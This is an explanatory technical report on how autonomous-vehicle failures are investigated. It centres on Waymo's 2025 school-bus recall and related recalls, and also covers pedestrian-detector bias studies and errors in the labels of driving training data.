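A car can drive dangerously even when each of its goals is reasonable, because two goals can require opposite actions at the same moment. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove past them. An American school bus at a stop flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and every US state bans drivers from passing while the arm is out. Vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

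Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, though it knew of no collisions. It left the cause field blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), but its description of the defect explains the behaviour in more detail than most recall reports do.

### How a car that had stopped drove on

Waymo's account has five steps:

1. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses.
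2. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September.
3. A car running this release stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
4. While the car was yielding, the software concluded that it might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle.
5. The software put clearing the way ahead of waiting, so the car drove on before the bus had turned off its signals.

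The first step was in place before the August release, and Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with that release. The company did not describe how the software weighed the two goals. A cost function with invented numbers can show how a new prediction might change which goal the software favours.

Suppose that passing a bus with active signals costs 10 points and holding up a priority vehicle costs 20. If $p$ is the probability that the car is holding one up, waiting has an expected cost of $20p$ and driving on costs 10. The car therefore waits as long as

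$$20p < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.5$$

The old prediction model treats a stopped school bus as likely to stay where it is and sets $p$ at 0.1. The expected penalty for waiting is 2 points, so the car waits. The new model is more sensitive to signs that a vehicle is about to pull away, and it sets $p$ at 0.6. The expected penalty for waiting is now 12 points, so the car drives on. The penalties themselves haven't changed, so an investigator who compared the cost function before and after the release would find no difference.

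The new predictions may have been at least as accurate as the old ones. The driver of a school bus at a stop intends to move off, often within a minute, so a model that predicts this is in one sense better. The mistake may have been to infer from the driver's intention that the car was in the way. Waymo did not specify whether the prediction or the inference was wrong.

### Why separate tests would miss the fault

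Engineers could test each part of the invented system and find nothing wrong.

| Part tested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of not holding up priority vehicles | An ambulance approaches from behind on an open road, $p$ = 0.95 | Car moves aside |
| Rule for school buses | A bus stops with its lights flashing, and the old model puts $p$ at 0.1 | Car waits |
| New prediction model | 1,000 recorded vehicles | 950 correct predictions, up from 930 |
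| All three together | A bus stops with its lights flashing, and the new model puts $p$ at 0.6 | Car drives on |

If five of the 1,000 recorded vehicles were school buses at stops, the new model could get all five wrong and still look like an improvement. Only the last test reveals the problem, and engineers working on prediction would have little reason to run it.

The school calendar may have made the real fault harder to find. Austin's school year began on 19 August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The release was dated the next day, so any road testing in the weeks before it probably involved few school buses.

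A long safety record gives little protection against this kind of fault. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, a month before the release. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised the analysis of the Cruise crash, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the violations were new behaviour, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo's own account implies that the behaviour was new, at least for the violations it explains.

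In the invented example, counterfactual replay would not identify one faulty part either, because three different changes pass the but-for test. The car waits if engineers restore the old prediction model, delete the goal of clearing the way, or rank waiting for a school bus above that goal.

Waymo chose the third option, ranking one goal above the other. It wrote that after the update, the software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. This was probably the best of the three options. Restoring the old model would have left a conflict that the next prediction update could trigger, and deleting the goal of moving out of the way would have left cars blocking ambulances. Ranking the goals still leaves hard cases, such as an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi that is waiting for a school bus.

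### Twelve citations and 24 violations

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. Bus cameras in the Austin Independent School District in Texas recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

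Waymo did not say where it received its 12 citations. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's violations would remain unexplained. Some of the seven may date from before mid-September, when few cars had the new release. Waymo may have traced others to a different cause, or may not yet have received the citations, which the district sends by post. Waymo also wrote that its engineers found the defect in October while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which suggests that some cars were already passing buses before the increase.

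The district's lawyers thought they had evidence that the repair had failed. Austin ISD (2025) wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo gave assurances, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during school bus hours, but Waymo refused.

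The five violations don't show that the update failed, because all five cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November. The district was right that its students were still at risk, but determining whether the update had failed would require knowing which software version each car was running.

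Later violations are harder to explain away. On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, a car passed a bus that was loading students. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told FOX Business for *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The district recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought its total to 24. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong.)

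Waymo reported a "material improvement" after the update. The district's figures are consistent with an improvement but do not establish one. Before the update, there were about 1.5 violations a week. Afterwards, there were five in eight weeks, roughly three of which were school holidays, or about one per school week. At the old rate, five school weeks would produce seven or eight violations on average, but there would be five or fewer by chance more than 20% of the time. This calculation assumes that the number of Waymo cars near the buses stayed the same.

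One cause can explain all 24 violations only if the August release had reached the cars involved in the earliest ones and the November update failed to resolve the conflict. Both are possible, but several pieces of evidence suggest that some cars instead failed to recognise the bus's signals.

### Signs of a second cause

Waymo's description of the defect covers cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that many of the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, pausing and then going. That fits Waymo's description well, but he also said that some did not stop at all before approaching the bus. A car that never begins to yield has not reached the third step of Waymo's account, so a conflict that arises during yielding can't explain its behaviour.

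In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, which it described as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data is useful for a perception system that has trouble recognising some buses' lights, but would do much less for a planner that drives on even when the system has recognised the lights. Waymo therefore evidently thought perception was worth examining.

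Hafezizadeh said another two or three violations followed. This does not mean the session failed, because recordings cannot affect how a car drives until engineers have used them to update its software, and Waymo said in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned.

An event in Atlanta, Georgia, raises the same question about perception. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo said at the time that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*).

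The recall report dates the first known event resulting from the defect to the same day, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then continued. The two accounts may or may not describe the same event. If they do, Waymo has given two explanations for it. Both could be true, but they would require different repairs, because a car that can't detect the signals won't wait for them, whatever priority its software gives to waiting.

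### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

The best-documented violation happened after the update. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way on the undivided road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened from video:

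1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it.

Nobody was hurt. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if the agent had answered correctly, so the agent's mistake was a but-for cause of its moving. That mistake does not explain why the car needed the agent's input. The perception system may have had low confidence in its reading of the lights and arms, or Waymo may have required a person to confirm what the system had already detected.

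Even if the November update worked as Waymo described, it might not have prevented this. It made the software prioritise waiting when a bus had active signals. After the agent answered "No", the software may have treated the signals as off, in which case the new priority would not have applied. The same would happen if the perception system missed the signals and the software did not ask a person.

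An investigator with the car's log could separate these explanations.

| Suspected cause | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| Update not yet installed | A software version from before 5 November 2025 |
| Conflict between goals | The software detects the signals, then plans to move when it concludes that the car is in the way |
| Signals not recognised | The object list contains the bus but no active lights or stop arm |
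| Wrong remote advice | A question and an answer, followed by a change of plan |

NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for most of this evidence in a letter of 3 December 2025. The agency told Waymo to supply the software version for each incident, video of any remote assistance, and a rendering of the car's planned paths alongside the predicted paths of other road users. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020 and the grounds on which the software or a remote agent may decide to pass a stopped school bus.

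### NHTSA's query into the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's update was an adequate remedy. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update.

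That finding is strong evidence that the update did not end the violations. It is much weaker evidence that the update had no effect, because the defective release was in wide use for only about two months, far less time than has passed since. A fair comparison needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped bus, but it has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

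Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March". If that is right, something it did in early 2026 probably helped. But citations seem to have continued until about four months after the update, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Citations also depend on somebody recording the violation. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, while Atlanta relies on people who happen to see a car pass.

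Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the missing number of encounters. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo, when announcing the recall, said it believed the update had made its cars better than people at this task. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. By January 2026, Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, compared with 24 to Waymo. Assuming both figures cover the same months, Waymo's cars did worse than average if they made up less than about one in 290 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. Their share may well have been that low, but neither side has published the number of encounters needed to check.

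The NTSB is investigating the 12 January event and similar ones in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It released its preliminary report in March 2026, but in November it was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Testing goals together

The part of this case that Waymo has explained suggests three checks. Engineers can begin by listing the planner's goals and every pair that could apply at the same time. Twenty goals make a manageable 190 pairs, many of which will never conflict. For each of the others, somebody has to write down which goal should take precedence and under what conditions. Waiting for a school bus and clearing the way for a priority vehicle would be one such pair. Keeping up progress and staying behind police who are holding back traffic might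 be another, since a Waymo car tried to overtake a police roadblock shortly before the company's freeway recall of November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The second check is to test each pair of goals in a scene where both apply, using values across the prediction's full range. In the invented example, engineers would place the car in front of a school bus with flashing lights and set $p$ by hand to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The car would drive on at every value above 0.5. It would have failed this test before the August release, even with the old prediction model installed, because the test does not depend on how often a model produces a high value. Engineers can test remote advice the same way, by giving the car a wrong "No" while the stop arm is out and checking whether that one mistake makes it go.

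A car that passes tests on every pair of goals can still fail when three goals apply at once, such as when an ambulance is behind it, a school bus is ahead and a cyclist is alongside. Twenty goals make 1,140 groups of three, so engineers would probably have to test only the most dangerous ones.

The third check is to repeat the tests after every change to the prediction model, including changes that improve its average accuracy. It also helps to run the old and new models on the same recorded drives and count how often each pair of goals conflicts. If the old model classified a waiting car as holding up a school bus in 2 of 1,000 encounters and the new model does so in 150, that increase is a warning even if the car never drove on in the recordings.

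Waymo instead found its conflict on public roads. The company decided to install a fix 38 days after the first known event, and the last car received it 18 days later. A comparison on recorded drives could have revealed the problem before the release if the recordings had included enough school buses. Drives from July, when most schools are closed, would have included too few.

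## Checking what the training data leave out

A model trained only on drives from July would also get little practice with the flashing lights and stop arms of school buses. Gaps like this usually result from where and when the cars record, which recordings engineers keep, and how training weights them, rather than from a decision to leave something out. An investigator who suspects a gap has to show both that it exists and that it caused the error, because a model can fail even on things that were common in its training data.

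### How gaps turn into errors

Suppose 3% of the pedestrians in a training set are children, and training could produce either of two detectors. Detector A misses 10% of adults and 40% of children, and detector B misses 11% of adults and 20% of children. A's average miss rate is 10.9% and B's is 11.3%, so training that minimises the average will favour A, even though B misses half as many children.

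Collection routes affect which people appear in the training data. A fleet that records in a business district during office hours will record few children, because most are at school. Filters can make the gap worse. To save storage, a company might keep a clip only when its current detector was unsure about something. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it discards scenes in which the detector was confidently wrong, so the next version can't learn from them.

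A model can be confident about something it has never seen because of how many classifiers calculate confidence. They give each label a score $z$ and convert the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A person might cross the road in an inflatable dinosaur costume. If the classifier gives "background" a score of 6, "pedestrian" 2 and "vehicle" 1, the probability of "background" is about 98%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, even if the object resembles nothing in the training data. The 98% therefore compares the labels with each other and does not measure how familiar the object is.

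### Early studies of skin tone and age

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested whether detectors work equally well on people with lighter and darker skin. They used BDD100K, which contains street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Among the pedestrians whose skin tone they could label in the training images, about 3.5 times as many had lighter skin as darker skin. They scored detectors by average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct.

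The result depended heavily on how closely a detector's box had to match the true box to count as correct. Overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. With a required overlap of 75%, eight ready-made detectors averaged 67.1 on lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9 on darker-skinned ones. With a required overlap of 50%, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. A box of the right size that is a fifth of its width too far to one side has an overlap of 67%, so it counts as correct only under the 50% requirement. The detectors were finding both groups about equally often but drawing looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box could make a car misjudge someone's position, but that is a much smaller error than not detecting them.

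The test set was also small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score could be off by about 8 points for the larger group and 17 for the smaller. All eight detectors did better on lighter-skinned people at 75% overlap, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all tested on the same 487 people. If the 100 darker-skinned pedestrians happened to be hard to box tightly, every detector would show a gap.

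Wilson and colleagues ruled out partly hidden people as the explanation, since the gap remained when they removed them. They also found no sign that darkness was responsible, though only 15 of the darker-skinned pedestrians appeared at night. The imbalance in BDD100K can't explain the result for the eight detectors, because none of them had been trained on that dataset.

In a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four data sets. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The table gives the differences in miss rate (the share of people a detector fails to find) in percentage points. A minus sign means that detectors missed darker-skinned people less often.

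| Comparison | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children against adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Darker against lighter skin | 7.52 | −0.44 |
| Darker against lighter skin, by day | 7.14 | −0.15 |
| Darker against lighter skin, at night | 9.86 | −3.16 |

The revised version no longer supports the finding in the original title. None of its average skin-tone differences is statistically significant, and the three detectors with a significant overall difference missed lighter-skinned people more often. Both versions use the same eight detectors and the same numbers of labelled people, so the change probably came from how Li and colleagues ran or scored the detectors.

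The skin-tone labels cover 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, the same numbers as in Wilson and colleagues' training set. The two studies therefore seem to have used many of the same people, and their results agree quite well once both require an overlap of 50%. However, a sample of this size could easily hide a real difference of three points in either direction. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) repeats the original result, citing Li and colleagues for higher error rates on darker-skinned pedestrians.

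The gap for children remained after the revision. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. Darkness made both groups harder to detect, and at night the detectors missed 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults. The gap was three points wider at night than by day, but the night images included only about 70 children, so this increase could be due to chance.

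The eight detectors missed women and men at similar rates by day. At night, they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the detectors.

A detector can have a small gap between its miss rates for children and adults and still miss many children. CSP had the smallest gap, 12.68 points, but missed half of the children. Cascade R-CNN had a gap of 21.44 points but missed only 26.57% of children, which is lower than PRNet's miss rate for adults. Cascade R-CNN would therefore be a better choice than CSP for protecting children, even though CSP would rank first on fairness alone.

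### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, looking at posture instead of age or skin tone. The detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, held their arms straight, or were side-on to the camera. The last group matters most for safety, because a person crossing in front of a car is usually side-on, as the woman in Tempe was.

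Detectors missed pedestrians more often when the legs were hidden than when the head or upper body was. For Cascade R-CNN, which again had the lowest overall miss rate, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 9.6 points and a hidden right shoulder raised it by 7.6. Parked cars hide the legs before the upper body, so this weakness is likely to show up on ordinary streets.

The result for arms suggests that missing data may not explain every gap. About 75% of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet detectors missed them more often than people with bent arms. Side views were slightly more common than back views (31.3% against 30.1%). These figures describe the test images, and the detectors were trained on other sets, but straight arms are presumably common there too. Straight arms may give a person a plainer outline that is easier to confuse with a post.

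A controlled experiment gives better evidence about cause. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images of faces by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained face detectors with one ethnic group left out at a time. Leaving out Black people increased the disparity between groups more than leaving out any other group. Because the researchers removed the data themselves, the result shows that missing data can widen the disparity. The size of the effect may be quite different for whole pedestrians seen from a car.

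A car that detects all pedestrians equally well may still treat them unequally. Human drivers yield less readily to some pedestrians depending on race and gender, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) found that general-purpose language models can reproduce such biases when they make the driving decision. Training the perception system on more images of the affected pedestrians would not fix this, because the system already detects them. An investigator could test for this bias by keeping the scene and the detections the same, changing only the description of the pedestrian, and checking whether the car still yields.

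### Auditing a detector

An auditor has to choose the confidence threshold before counting misses. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and the car ignores boxes that score below the threshold. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted and 61% when a box needed a score of at least 0.75. A low threshold reduces misses but lets through more false alarms.

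Suppose a detector, at the threshold used in the car, misses 60 of 300 children and 150 of 1,500 adults. The miss rates are 20% and 10%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two shares is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates for children and adults, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of each. With these figures, it is

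$$0.10 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0244$$

or about 5 to 15 points. The 300 children contribute most of the uncertainty, so labelling more adults would hardly narrow it.

The formula assumes that every pedestrian is a separate case. If the images came from video and showed 60 children and 300 adults five times each, the detector might well miss the same child in all five images. In the worst case, the sample is effectively a fifth as large, and the interval runs from about −1 to 21 points. The auditor could then no longer rule out a gap of zero.

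The next step is to look for confounders, which are other differences between the groups that could produce the gap. Children have smaller boxes in an image, and small boxes are harder to detect. Li and colleagues suggest box size as an explanation because undetected pedestrians and children both tend to have small boxes, but that similarity doesn't show that size causes the gap. A better test compares children and adults whose boxes are similar in size. Here are the same 1,800 people, split at a height of 110 pixels, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues also use to divide their sample.

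| Height in the image | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 110 pixels | 54 of 180 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| 110 pixels or more | 6 of 120 (5%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |
| All | 60 of 300 (20%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) |

Within each size the gap vanishes. It would be a mistake to conclude that the detector is equally safe for children, because a box can be small for two reasons. A person's height in the image is roughly

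$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

where $H$ is real height, $d$ is distance and $f$ is a property of the camera. If $f$ is 2,000 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall is 55 pixels high at 40 metres, and an adult of 1.7 metres is that size at 62 metres. A car doing 11 metres per second takes two seconds to cover the difference. If the detector needs 55 pixels, it will detect the adult two seconds before it would detect a child in the same place.

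Distance is a confounder in this audit if the children in the sample happened to stand further away than the adults. Height is not a confounder, because children are also shorter than adults on real roads. The auditor should therefore compare children and adults at the same distance to measure how dangerous the detector is for children. Comparing them at the same size in pixels helps to find the cause, and in this example it suggests that the detector needs to get better at detecting people of any age who appear small in the image.

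Audits need to treat occlusion, where something blocks part of the view, with the same care. A parked car hides more of a child than of an adult, so an audit that excludes partly hidden people would miss part of the danger to children. But more training data won't help a system see a child who is completely hidden behind an SUV, as the girl in Santa Monica was.

### From a missed image to a collision

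Li and colleagues' figures do not mean that a robotaxi misses 44% of children, because it usually has several cameras, and often lidar and radar, and it follows each person over many images.

How much those extra images help depends on whether the misses repeat. Consider two detectors that each miss 20% of children in single images. The first misses every child in a random fifth of the images, so the chance that it misses one child five times in a row is

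$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The second misses one child in five every time, perhaps because of a coat that matches the background. Five images take half a second at ten per second, and after that time the second detector is still missing 20% of the children. The single-image miss rate is the same for both. An auditor therefore needs video, and should count how long each person goes undetected while the car could still stop.

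Studies also often leave out distant people, who are the hardest to detect. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues used only those taller than 60 pixels. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal-camera images, takes 50 metres as the minimum distance at which a car doing 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian. At that distance, a child about a metre tall is only 16.5 or 23.3 pixels high, depending on the sensor. Cameras differ in resolution, so these pixel counts are not directly comparable, but the cut-offs probably excluded many of the people a fast car has to detect early.

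Some misses also matter more than others, and Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that the standard scores don't show this. They sort detection errors into types by fixed rules, using outlines of every object in an image, and then calculate a miss rate from the filtered errors. This is an improvement for choosing a detector, but an estimate of crash risk would also need to include the car's speed and what the pedestrian does next.

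### A towed truck, chains and floodwater

Three of Waymo's recalls concern situations that look like obvious gaps in training data, but Waymo did not name missing data as the cause in any of them. The filings describe failures at different stages.

| Recall | Vehicles | Failure described | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24E013, towed truck | 444 | Wrong prediction of the truck's motion | "NR" (not reported) |
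| 25E034, chains and gates | 1,212 | Detection or response | "NR" |
| 26E026, flooded lanes | 3,791 | Wrong response to water it had detected | Left blank |

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. If so, it had almost certainly detected the pickup.

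The prediction model's training data may have contained no vehicles towed like this. But a hand-written rule could have produced the same error, such as one that assumes a towed vehicle stays directly behind the tow truck. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to know how the software calculated the path and how many similar cases were in the training data.

Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is surely true per mile driven. However, every car in the fleet ran similar software, so each one that met the pickup was likely to make the same mistake. With human drivers, we can infer little from one driver's collision about whether the next will also crash.

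The filing on collisions with chains and gates is less specific. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded. There were 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. NHTSA had raised seven of them, and Waymo reported the other nine. Some cars may have failed to recognise a chain, while others may have recognised a gate but misjudged whether it would open. The filing doesn't give the number of each kind, so readers can't tell how many of the collisions better training data would have prevented.

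Waymo wrote that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but did not give a rate. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still installing the update, so the car involved may have had the old or the new software.

The flood recall is the clearest of the three. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek.

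Thousands of extra flood images might not have helped, because the car had already recognised the danger. The fault could lie in a cost function that too heavily penalises stopping on a fast road, where another driver might hit the car from behind. The filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which fits that explanation. Missing data could also be the cause, since the software may have detected the water but misjudged its depth. Replaying the incident with the correct depth entered could show which explanation is right.

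### Comparing the remedies

Reweighting makes errors on a chosen group count for more during training. Wilson and colleagues tried it on a detector trained on BDD100K and measured the effect on both groups using average precision at 75% overlap.

| Weight on darker-skinned pedestrians | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
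| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Both groups gained, so there was no sign of harm to the common case. But the gap barely closed, and the differences between the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. Oddly, the extra weight on darker-skinned people helped lighter-skinned people almost as much, possibly because it raised the weight on people in general, relative to background and other objects. The researchers could have checked this by putting the same extra weight on lighter-skinned pedestrians, or on both groups.

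Reweighting training examples cannot add information. If a training set contains five wheelchair users, giving them a weight of 100 makes errors on those five people count more during training, and the model may learn to recognise their particular chairs rather than wheelchair users in general.

Targeted collection adds information. Waymo, for example, held a session with seven borrowed school buses in Austin, but it did not publish the effect on recognition. Moussi and colleagues' experiment suggests that adding examples of a missing group should narrow the gap. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* reports that other researchers have used data collection to reduce the age gap in earlier pedestrian detectors. It is still unclear how much collection would help a current driving system. Collection is also slow for dangerous events such as floods, because few people want to drive into them.

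Engineers can create synthetic scenes instead, with as many floods, chains or children as they like. Li and colleagues decided against generated images even for testing, because such images can look unnatural. A model trained on them may learn to recognise simulated water rather than real water. Engineers should therefore measure the improvement on real images kept out of training, so they still need to collect some. They should also test on ordinary dry roads, because a model trained on thousands of artificial floods may mistake shadows for water.

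Restricting where and when a car drives works faster than any retraining. Waymo did this on the day of the San Antonio flood, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It offered the restrictions as an interim remedy. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the company still had to describe a final remedy.

The restrictions failed within a month. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car in Atlanta drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. The National Weather Service had not yet issued the flood alerts that Waymo relies on, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Such restrictions protect a car only from floods that somebody predicts. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already closed San Antonio in late April. The halt presumably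 prevented further flood incidents in those cities, but it also stopped every ordinary trip. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that the pause was responsible in the short term but that a robotaxi service has to be able to work in bad weather.

Caution about flooding caused disruption again in November 2026, when Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The same day, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). The car in San Antonio should have stopped too. A test of the final remedy therefore needs both shallow and deep water, with separate counts of the floods a car enters and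 the passable streets it blocks.

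## Checking for wrong labels and tampered data

Collecting more recordings of floods or wheelchair users helps only if the labels are right. Training treats each label as the correct answer, so if labellers leave the wheelchair users unmarked in a thousand new clips, the model learns from those clips to treat them as background. An investigator who finds plenty of relevant examples in the training data therefore still has to check their labels. Most wrong labels are accidents, but someone with access to the data can also add them deliberately.

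### How people and models label driving data

Labellers draw a box around each object in an image or lidar scan and choose a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". Companies now leave much of this work to models. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a process in which hand-written rules calculate how objects move, models label scenes in bulk, and people review the complex or ambiguous cases. Review is slow because a labelling model's errors are unpredictable, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

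Errors in these boxes can spread to other training data. Labels for prediction models are usually based on the output of detection and tracking systems, as *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. If the tracker confuses two cyclists as they pass each other, the prediction model trains on a path that neither of them rode. Sensor errors spread in the same way. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) shows a failed label for a recording from the nuScenes dataset, in which the car's own path jumps around off the road, probably because of faulty camera calibration or depth estimates.

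End-to-end systems can train without bounding boxes, but their developers still use labels to score tests and to find scenes worth training on. PlusAI (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, argues that such systems only move the labels "out of the loss function". A wrong label may then distort test results without affecting the model.

Some driving models also train on written reasons for each manoeuvre. NVIDIA generates such reasons automatically, and they scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' reasons on 8,000 clips. The score doesn't measure accuracy, because two correct explanations can use different words, but it is low enough that many of the reasons could be wrong.

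In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes and sorted labelling errors into 18 types. These include missing objects, wrong classes, and sensors that gave different positions for the same object. One expert described uncertainty over whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Another complained that labellers get no feedback, so "mistakes get repeated". Interviews can't show how common each error is. The researchers also dropped topics that came up three times or fewer, which may have removed some rare but dangerous errors.

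### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose many similar training examples show a cyclist at true distance $y$. Each label contains an error $b$ that all the labels share and a random error $\varepsilon_i$. A model that minimises the average squared error will output the average label:

$$\bar{y} = y + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i$$

The random part of the labelling error shrinks as the number of examples grows. If labellers misplace the cyclist by about a metre at random, 10,000 examples reduce this error to about a centimetre. If they all place the cyclist half a metre too far ahead, the model will do the same however many examples it gets.

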